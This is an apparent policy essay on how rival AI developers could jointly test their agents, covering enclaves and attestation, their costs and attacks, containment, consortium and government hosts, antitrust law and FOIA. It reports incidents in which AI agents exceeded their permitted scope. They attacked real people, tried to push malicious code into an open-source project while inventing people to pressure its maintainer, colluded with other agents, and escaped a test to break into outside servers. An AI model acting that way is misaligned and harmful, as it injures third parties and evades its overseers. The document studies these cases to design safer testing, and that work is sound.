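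The hardware is expensive too. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. Storing the weights alone takes 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, and the host has to run two such models at once. A developer might also have to hand over the software that runs its model, which it may have written for its own data centres.

A developer could still deliver a version trained to do well in the trial and then launch a different one. To detect this, someone would have to compare the hash with the files behind the launched product, which again requires the developer's cooperation.

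### Running the agents in enclaves

An enclave encrypts everything in its main memory with a key that the chip creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. The machine's operator can switch the enclave off but isn't supposed to be able to read what is inside it.

Remote attestation lets a developer check a remote enclave before sending it model weights. As Trask and colleagues explain, the manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate that anyone can use to verify the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results. The developer sends its weights only if the signature is valid and the hashes match those of the software it has approved. Its request also includes a fresh random number that must appear in the signed reply, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

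Someone has to know which software a hash stands for. If the code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can build it and compare the hashes. The lowest layers of the chip's own software are closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

Attestation also ties a result to the model that produced it, which the relay arrangement does not do. An enclave can hash the weights it receives and include that hash in a signed report alongside the result.

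A cross-play trial could give each agent its own enclave and put the host's task, relay and scoring program in another. B's agent would read A's messages, but B's engineers wouldn't, unless the approved software released them. The host could then reuse its test items. The developers would still need transcripts of failed runs to repair their agents, so the enclaves would have to release some of what they protect. Nobody has publicly reported building such a system. Each pilot so far has put one model and one set of test questions in an enclave.

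#### What the pilots found

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined ran a small test with staff from Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The test, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for the real secrets. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

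*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that publishes a signed record linking hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. A user who later talks to the model in another enclave can check that it is the one that earned that score. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics chip. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip.

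The paper's introduction puts the cost of using the enclave at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a graphics chip. The second figure should be about 48, because the paper's price table lists 100,000 tokens at $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The 21.7 figure compares an ordinary processor outside an enclave with the graphics chip. Most of the extra cost came from doing without a graphics chip, and newer enclaves can include one.

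The Google DeepMind pilot that Isaac and colleagues announced in August 2026 was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was already on the market and ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, tested it with the industry group MLCommons's reserve questions, which no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

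Each side wants to inspect the other's code to make sure it won't secretly send data out, but the code may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out the sensitive parts. The enclave then checks that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The pilot didn't fully achieve this because removing all of Google's proprietary code was too much work, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own service also verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore had to trust the company it was testing more than the design intends, and five rivals might be less willing to do so.

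#### What enclaves cost

Several groups have measured how much confidential mode slows a model down on Nvidia's chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) is the earliest of these studies. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on a newer chip. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used the latest generation of chips. Yin, Wang, Asad and Grunseid all work for confidential-computing companies.

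| Source | Chip | Reported throughput overhead |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 35–63% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |

The figures differ so much because the delay comes from moving data into and out of the protected area, which depends on the software and on how many requests the chip handles at once. The calculation itself hardly slows down. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one test by changing a single setting. Attestation takes little time, about 1.2 seconds in the tests by Schambach and colleagues.

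A trial is short, so even the highest of these overheads would be bearable. People's time is the larger burden. Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review, not computing, are now the main bottleneck, and a trial with five developers would have far more code to approve than a two-party test. Building the software has been expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation* records a single grant of $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves for testing advanced models.

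Model size remains a technical obstacle because the largest models will need confidential clusters of several servers, which Trask and colleagues list as future work. Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight chips in confidential mode, all in one server. Yin and Wang warn that on the B300 servers they tested, a user can't yet verify the software that controls the connections between chips.

#### Known weaknesses

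Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe the most serious published attack, *TEE.fail*. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and its socket and observes the encrypted traffic, and used it to extract a key that Intel machines use for attestation. They could then forge attestation reports for a machine with no protection, and the machine also passed Nvidia's check. A developer that believed such a report would send its weights to an unprotected computer. The attacker needs physical access and, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes, must also compromise the operating system.

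*TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) reports that Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this type outside what their products are meant to stop, so users have to make sure they can trust whoever runs the data centre. The paper suggests verifying that the machine is in a known secure location, or accepting only processors on an approved list.

The choice of building therefore matters almost as much in a joint trial as the choice of chip. If A's agent runs in A's own data centre, A's staff could tamper with the machine and forge the report, so the host would again have to trust A. If it runs in the host's building, A has to trust the host's staff. Google competes with the other developers, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so a large cloud company, otherwise the obvious compromise, may not be neutral. The developers would have to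 find a data centre that all of them accept.

Repeating each test on chips from several manufacturers would make results harder to forge. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also makes secrets less safe, since breaking any one enclave is enough to leak them.

Other attacks don't require anyone to touch the machine. *OTRO* (2026) describes one called TDXRay, in which a malicious operator reconstructs a prompt by watching which parts of memory a program uses as it splits the prompt into tokens. The reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals, even though the memory stayed encrypted. In a trial, those prompts would include the scaffold's hidden instructions. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says programmers can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines for the software inside the enclave, but attestation can't confirm that they succeeded. *Bilateral Protection for Private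 LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) explains that attestation proves which program is running but doesn't limit what leaks through timing or traffic.

Ordinary administration can also leave a security hole. Schambach and colleagues warn that in a common cloud set-up, an administrator can log in to a confidential machine with full privileges. They propose giving the decryption keys only to the approved program, after it has passed its own attestation. A host would have to show the developers that it had closed this route.

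### Keeping the agents contained

The agents themselves can also cause harm outside the trial. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from July 2026, during a test in which the institute, a public body, had access to rival developers' models. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

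In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

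The agents used access that the institute had given them and didn't break out of their test environment. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The activity began on July 25, and nobody noticed until July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of that.

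An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. In a joint trial, contact like this would bypass the relay, so the host's logs would be incomplete and runs the host counted as independent would have influenced each other.

A host should therefore keep the agents off the internet unless a task requires it, and copy any software they need into the test environment beforehand. The agents should contact each other only through the relay, and the host should wipe all accounts and files after every run. A person or monitoring program has to watch the agents work and be able to stop them. The host should also confirm that each task has a permitted solution. UK AISI has since adopted tighter network controls, live monitoring and extra checks on its tasks.

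Isolation doesn't prevent a host from studying dangerous behaviour. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain.

Containment is weakest in the relay arrangement. The host controls the simulated tools, but A's agent runs on A's servers and may find a way to use any internet connection they have. The host can require A to close the connection but can't easily check that A has done so. The host has the most control when it holds the weights. With enclaves, the approved software can block outgoing traffic, but the host can't read the activity inside, so the monitor has to run in the enclave too, and every developer has to approve it. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model altered its own scaffold, because the hash would no longer match. That may be optimistic, since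 the chip hashes the software as it loads and might miss a later change.

#### Who answers for harm

UK AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, about the incident. It also helped GitHub remove what the agent had left there and contacted others who were affected. UK AISI acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour and planned a review by METR, an independent evaluator.

Responsibility would be harder to assign in a joint trial. If A's agent persuaded B's agent to send a harmful file to a stranger through a connection the host forgot to close, A, B and the host would all have contributed to the harm. The stranger shouldn't have to wait for a remedy while they argue over who is responsible.

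A sensible default is for the host to be responsible to outsiders for anything that leaves the environment it controls. It could then recover its costs from a developer that misreported which safeguards were on. In the relay arrangement, each developer would be responsible for whatever leaves its own servers, because nobody else can block it. The host and every developer should each be able to stop the trial immediately, without first agreeing on whose agent is at fault.

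## Could an industry consortium be the host?

A relay, a guarded facility or a set of enclaves needs an organisation to hire the staff, sign the contracts and choose the tests. The developers could form an industry consortium to do this, and fund and govern it together. Makers of Wi-Fi equipment did something similar with the Wi-Fi Alliance, which sets common tests and authorises outside laboratories to run them on its members' products.

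### How a member-run trial would work

The five developers from the earlier example could organise their trials like this:

1. They sign one agreement on secrecy, publication and what each may do with the others' messages. Each appoints a director, and together they add several directors from outside the industry.
2. The consortium hires a laboratory that competes with none of them. The directors can't see individual results or dismiss the laboratory in the middle of a round.
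3. Members' engineers and outside experts agree on a common test plan, which sets the kinds of task, the scoring and the number of runs. The laboratory writes the test items and keeps them secret until it uses them.
4. The laboratory holds a round every three months. Every member enters an agent each time, whether or not it has a launch coming.
5. The laboratory tells the two developers in a failed pairing what went wrong. Everyone else gets only totals.
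6. Each developer decides alone what to repair and when to launch.

Every member enters every round, so taking part doesn't suggest that a launch is near, whereas appearing on SIPit's list of participants could. But the fixed calendar wastes some of the testing. If each developer has an unreleased agent ready for half the rounds, independently of the others, only about a quarter of the pairings will be between two unreleased agents.

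### Three existing bodies

| | Frontier Model Forum | Agentic AI Foundation | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023 | 2025 | 2020 |
| Members | 6 companies | 247 organisations | more than 100 organisations |
| Chinese companies | none | Alibaba, Huawei, Lenovo | Alibaba on the founding board |
| Experience with unreleased products | information about risks, no known product tests | none known | computer systems not yet on sale |
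| Work related to joint agent trials | a shared method for rating jailbreaks | shared protocols for agents | a reliability standard for agents |

The Frontier Model Forum has the members a trial would most need. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its executive director lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names one board member from each company and reports operating revenue of $3 million for fiscal year 2025. OpenMined's grant for enclave software was more than three times that, so the Forum would probably have to hire a laboratory and raise extra money to pay for it.

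The Forum's members already share some confidential information under an agreement they all signed in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help build biological weapons. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement's scope as narrow, limited to key risks to national security and public safety. Eleven months later, Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The agreement might cover a finding that one agent had taught another to get around its safeguards. It wouldn't cover the sales-tax clash, so the members would need a new agreement for most of a cross-play trial.

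They have also shown they can agree on a method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common way to score jailbreaks on what they unlock and how easily attackers could find and use them. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and a trial would need the same check on its scoring. But rating a jailbreak after someone finds it is much less intrusive than running a rival's unreleased agent.

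The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, looks after open software for agents. It began with three projects, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reports 247 members, including Alibaba. Huawei and Lenovo joined in February, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

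This wide membership has less influence than its size suggests. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists eight Platinum memberships, which come with board seats and a fee of $350,000 each, and marks that tier "Not Available". DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* names the eight members, five of which also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The board's chair, Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services (*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, 2026).

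The Foundation aims to make agents interoperable, which fits the purpose of a trial. However, a shared protocol only ensures that one agent can read another's message. Both sides in the sales-tax example could follow the protocol and still record different totals. The Foundation also works in the open, so it would need a separate, confidential programme for unreleased agents.

MLCommons has the most relevant testing experience. It runs MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware in which companies measure their own systems under common rules and check each other's submissions before publication. Its "preview" category is open to systems that aren't on sale yet, provided they become available by a deadline. So rivals have accepted common rules for testing unreleased products, but they also accepted that the results would be public.

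MLCommons also tests language models for safety with its AILuminate benchmark and keeps some of the questions secret. Google DeepMind's enclave pilot used those secret questions on a model already on the market. In 2025 MLCommons started work on a standard for how reliably agents behave. Cross-play would have to be added to that work.

### What competition law forbids

Suppose A learns from a trial that C's next agent will launch in March and handles long jobs badly. A had planned to cut its prices in February but now decides to wait. Customers pay more, although A and C never discussed prices.

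US antitrust law bans price-fixing outright, but courts judge most exchanges of information by the "rule of reason", weighing the harms and benefits to competition. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that shared salary data, a federal appeals court considered how concentrated the market was and whether the data were current, specific and secret. Each of these factors would count against developers that shared launch dates or unreleased agents' scores with rivals.

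Technical cooperation can also turn into an agreement not to compete on quality. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They had held technical meetings with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust, and the three agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers could get into similar trouble if they agreed to aim no higher than the consortium's pass mark, or to delay every launch until all their agents passed.

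Users in Florida and California are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow their AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges possible harm to paying subscribers. The case gives these companies a strong reason to keep launch dates out of any joint tests, even though it isn't about testing.

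#### US protections for joint testing

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures two protections in antitrust cases. Courts must judge the ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, plus interest and costs. Antitrust plaintiffs can normally collect three times their losses.

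The Act covers experiments and the testing of prototypes, so it probably covers a cross-play trial. The Act excludes exchanges about prices, marketing or distribution that the venture doesn't reasonably need, which probably leaves launch dates unprotected. The government also publishes the participants' names, but this would reveal little if the rounds followed a fixed calendar.

In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that write voluntary standards and check products against them. The organisation must be open, balance the interests of those affected and allow appeals, among other conditions, so a club of six developers would struggle to qualify. The extension also protects only the organisation, so its members would still need to register as a research venture.

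Companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines from 2000. Those guidelines had described arrangements the agencies would normally not challenge. Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information, and Meserole told Congress that developers need to know what antitrust and export-control law allows.

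Lawyers disagree about how much this uncertainty matters. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a new law to keep antitrust from deterring legitimate security work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One doubted that safety could legally justify a loss of competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

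Before the first joint test, a consortium should probably ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter wouldn't stop private customers from suing, so the consortium should also notify the agencies under the 1984 research law, as amended, to limit the damages it might owe.

#### The proposed exemption

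The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would go further by letting companies exchange information and help each other test AI for defined security risks, including weapons development, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI that escapes human oversight. A test of whether two agents help each other switch off their monitoring would probably qualify, but a test of ordinary orders wouldn't.

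If the host mixed the two, both could lose the exemption, because other purposes may account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of the activity. The host would therefore need to run its security tests as a separate trial. The companies would have to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose in court, and limit other uses of what they learned. They couldn't exchange their own price or cost information, such as what it costs to run their agents. Before delaying a launch together, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing.

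The bill isn't law. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July, according to *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (wtfvote.us, 2026). *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives) contains a similar exemption, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an earlier effort in the Senate.

The bill's supporters come from well beyond the AI companies. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) quotes a health-sector security group, several policy organisations and a Google executive who expects the bill to help companies collaborate on benchmarks. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC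 chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports similar hostility from the Trump administration.

Much of this criticism concerns a coordinated slowdown. A trial in which each developer makes its own launch decision is easier to defend. Its organisers would be wise not to wait for Congress to grant an exemption, since even an existing one can lapse. According to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the 2015 law protecting companies that share cyber threat information has been extended only until December 11 by a stopgap.

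#### European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some exchanges of information as so harmful that the Commission needn't prove any effect on the market, including exchanges about future prices and future product features that matter to consumers. An unreleased agent's abilities could easily count as such features.

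One company can cause a violation by disclosing its plans to a rival that accepts the information and stays in the market, because the law presumes that the rival will use what it heard. If a rival shares an unwanted launch date, a developer should therefore object immediately and report the disclosure to the consortium's lawyer.

The host can be liable too. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings and handled sales data for cartels of chemical companies. It sold no chemicals, but the European Commission fined it €348,000, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2015. Being neutral wouldn't protect a host that knowingly passed launch plans between developers.

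### Passing on only totals

US agencies once published conditions for safe exchanges of information. They wrote them for health care, but other industries borrowed them:

- a third party collected the data;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five companies contributed to each figure, and none supplied more than 25% of it;
- nobody could identify an individual company's data.

The agencies withdrew these conditions in 2023, so meeting them no longer guarantees safety from antitrust challenge, but they are still a useful checklist. If n developers each enter one agent and the agents meet equally often, each developer accounts for 1/n of the entries. With five developers, each accounts for 20%, which satisfies both the five-company minimum and the 25% cap. With four, each accounts for 25%, which satisfies the cap but not the minimum.

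Even five developers may be too few to prevent identification, since developer A could deduce its rivals' failures in the sales-tax example. A trial with more developers would be safer. The host could also wait three months before publishing without delaying repairs.

The developers in a failed pairing can't wait that long, and a total wouldn't help them. The laboratory could tell them what caused the failure without revealing scores or launch dates. When engineers need the transcript, the developer could give it to a "clean team", a small group with no say in prices or release plans. The European guidelines recommend this kind of separation. It reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the engineers still learn how a rival's agent behaves.

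### What members would bring

A consortium's members know their agents better than any outsider. Their engineers could explain why a scaffold fails in a test environment and have already seen faults that would suggest good test items. An outside laboratory could spend months learning this. Members could also adopt any shared rules the trials show to be missing, such as one on sales tax.

The claim that a consortium would be quick has less support. The Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up information sharing, and its members signed an agreement to do so 20 months later. They spent part of that time working out the agreement's scope and legal protections. A trial agreement would have to cover live products as well as information, although the members could reuse some of their earlier work.

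Trust within the Forum is also limited. The Forum reports that its members share information successfully, which is encouraging, although the Forum is describing its own programme. But Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude while both were members, four months after they signed the agreement. The two companies also tested each other's models directly in 2025 instead of using the Forum as host.

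### Who writes the tests, and who is left out

Established companies could write tests that favour their own products. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipe in its model code. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law.

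Outside experts should hold a majority on the consortium committee that approves the test plan. Members could still propose tasks and point out mistakes, but none could reject a task just because its own agent did badly on it. The consortium could keep the test items secret but publish the plan, so that companies outside the consortium could spot any bias in it.

Newcomers are harder to accommodate. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required members to show that they could develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and to support the Forum financially for at least three years. A small company that builds agents on someone else's model would probably not qualify, even if its agents interacted with every member's agents. The Forum plans to pilot information sharing with other frontier developers, but that wouldn't help a company that doesn't develop frontier models.

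A consortium could instead let outsiders enter a single round on the same terms as members, which would also reduce its legal risk. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas association had denied its burner a seal of approval after unfair tests influenced by competitors. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. If customers began to require agents to pass the consortium's tests, an excluded developer could bring a similar claim.

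Publishing weights needn't disqualify a developer, since Meta, Google and OpenAI have all done so. Chinese developers are a harder case. Anthropic accuses several of them of distilling Claude, and the Senate bill treats distillation by Chinese-controlled companies as a security risk when it seriously threatens national security. But the members' agents will encounter Qwen and Kimi agents once deployed, so a trial without them would miss some of the most important pairings.

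The host could run Chinese developers' published models on its own machines and give those developers no transcripts. That would test today's Chinese agents without exposing the members' unreleased agents to a company suspected of distillation. But the host could not test the next Qwen or Kimi until its release. Alibaba or Moonshot AI could also reasonably object if the consortium published failures that they had no chance to examine.

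Members could also suppress unfavorable results. ETSI lets each company in a session withhold approval of the result, and a board made up entirely of developers might give itself the same power over a whole report. In a small trial, a member might be able to block the report just by threatening to leave.

The members could give up that power before anyone knows who will fail. Their agreement could let the laboratory publish the totals without board approval and keep the results of any member that leaves after testing starts. A developer could still refuse to join the next round.

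## Could a government institute be the host?

AI developers already share unreleased models with governments, though they won't share them with each other. In the United States, five rival developers have agreements with the same small office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. A consortium would have to build this kind of trust from nothing.

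### What CAISI already tests

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign testing agreements with CAISI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements also cover testing after release, so CAISI probably has less experience with unreleased models than that total suggests.

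Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Their agreements with CAISI also support testing in classified environments. Both suggest that developers have a lot of trust in CAISI's security. But evaluators from other parts of the government may also take part, so a developer that gives CAISI a model may in effect be showing it to several departments.

NIST doesn't mention any test in which two developers' models interacted. The closest example is from late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. Each of those tests involved only one developer's model.

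CAISI couldn't run a cross-play trial under these agreements alone. In the five-developer example, A's and C's agents disagree about sales tax. To explain the failure to A's engineers, CAISI might need to show them C's messages, and an agreement with A alone can't authorise that. The developers would still have to sign a joint agreement like the one a consortium needs, but they wouldn't have to find a host they trust with an unreleased model.

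### Thirty days before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gives agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

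The second is to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", early users that the developer and the government choose together. The access must come with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

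These windows could make cross-play easier to schedule. Suppose each of the five developers releases a covered model every 90 days, gives the government the full 30 days beforehand, and picks its dates independently. On any given day, the government has each developer's next model with probability 1/3. The chance that it has at least two of the five is

1 − (2/3)^5 − 5 × (1/3) × (2/3)^4 = 54%.

Any two developers' windows have a 2/3 chance of overlapping during the 90 days, and an overlap lasts 15 days on average. So about seven of the ten pairings would be possible in each cycle without anyone changing a launch date. Real launches also cluster. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

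However, the order's purpose is much narrower than a general trial's. The benchmark would fit a test of whether two agents help each other break into a network, but not one of whether they record the same total for a purchase. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so if an official leaked details of a model's abilities, the developer would have to rely on its own agreement with the government or on some other law.

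#### What is known of the framework

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but didn't publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep it private "baffling".

Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which cites people briefed at those meetings. The framework limits which government employees can use a model during the review, and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who opened it. A host would want these rules. But the review involves officials from several parts of the administration instead of one office, so more people could leak something.

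The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. A cross-play trial limited to these models would leave out agents built on Qwen, Kimi or any other model with published weights. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This would let the host test nearly finished products but leave developers less time to fix any problems the trial finds.

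### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law. On September 1 it sued four agencies to get a faster answer. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and that the lawsuit seeks only unclassified rules and the names of participants. New models arrive every few weeks or months, so rules released after a long court case could be useless. The complaint also argues that companies outside the process can't learn why the government excluded them.

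As a contrast, it cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argues that evaluators working on such failures can't tell whether the government's secret review tests for them.

The complaint has support from across the political spectrum. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The signatories to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

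The government released something at first. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported receiving 132 pages from Protect Democracy in mid-September, under the subtitle "Very partly". The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. But on October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found under the narrower terms. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of them:

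| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and a letter telling AI labs which partners had clearance for early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified national-security information, and the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Its Exemption 3 claim relied on the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice, and Exemption 4 protects companies' confidential information. The government used Exemption 4 for the partners' names because it had derived them from customer lists that developers submitted in confidence.

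The case for withholding the partners' names is fairly strong, since a developer's customer list has obvious commercial value. Withholding the framework is harder to defend. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, and in August a White House official told reporters that the framework being unclassified didn't mean officials would "broadcast" it. Parts of it, such as details of how the government stores models, could help a thief, but that would justify redacting those parts, not withholding all seven pages. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

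A host could avoid this dispute by publishing its rules and keeping only the participants' information secret. The FCC, for example, publishes its rules for handling a phone's schematics but keeps the schematics themselves confidential.

### Could a records request expose a trial?

FOIA lets anyone request a federal agency's records, so rivals and journalists could ask CAISI for the results of a trial. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Weights, hidden instructions and transcripts from an unreleased agent should easily qualify if the trial agreement includes that promise.

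The host's own findings have weaker protection. Suppose CAISI records that A's and C's agents failed 43 of 50 orders. The agents' messages came from the developers, but CAISI produced the count. Courts have applied Exemption 4 to government documents when releasing them would reveal what a company supplied, so CAISI could withhold an explanation that quoted A's instructions. But a requester could argue that the number 43 reveals no one's secret. A trial agreement should therefore specify who creates each record, and the developers might prefer that CAISI read some files on the developers' servers instead of keeping copies.

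The protection can also weaken over time. Since 2016, agencies have had to release a record unless they reasonably foresee harm from doing so or another law prohibits it. A request about an agent's unannounced abilities might therefore fail before the agent launches but succeed afterward.

If someone asks for a developer's information, the agency normally has to notify the developer and let it object. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, the developer can sue to stop it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, and the loss of the job. No private laboratory can threaten its staff with that. But the Act generally doesn't cover outside contractors, and one of the people who got into Claude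 Mythos Preview in April worked for a contractor.

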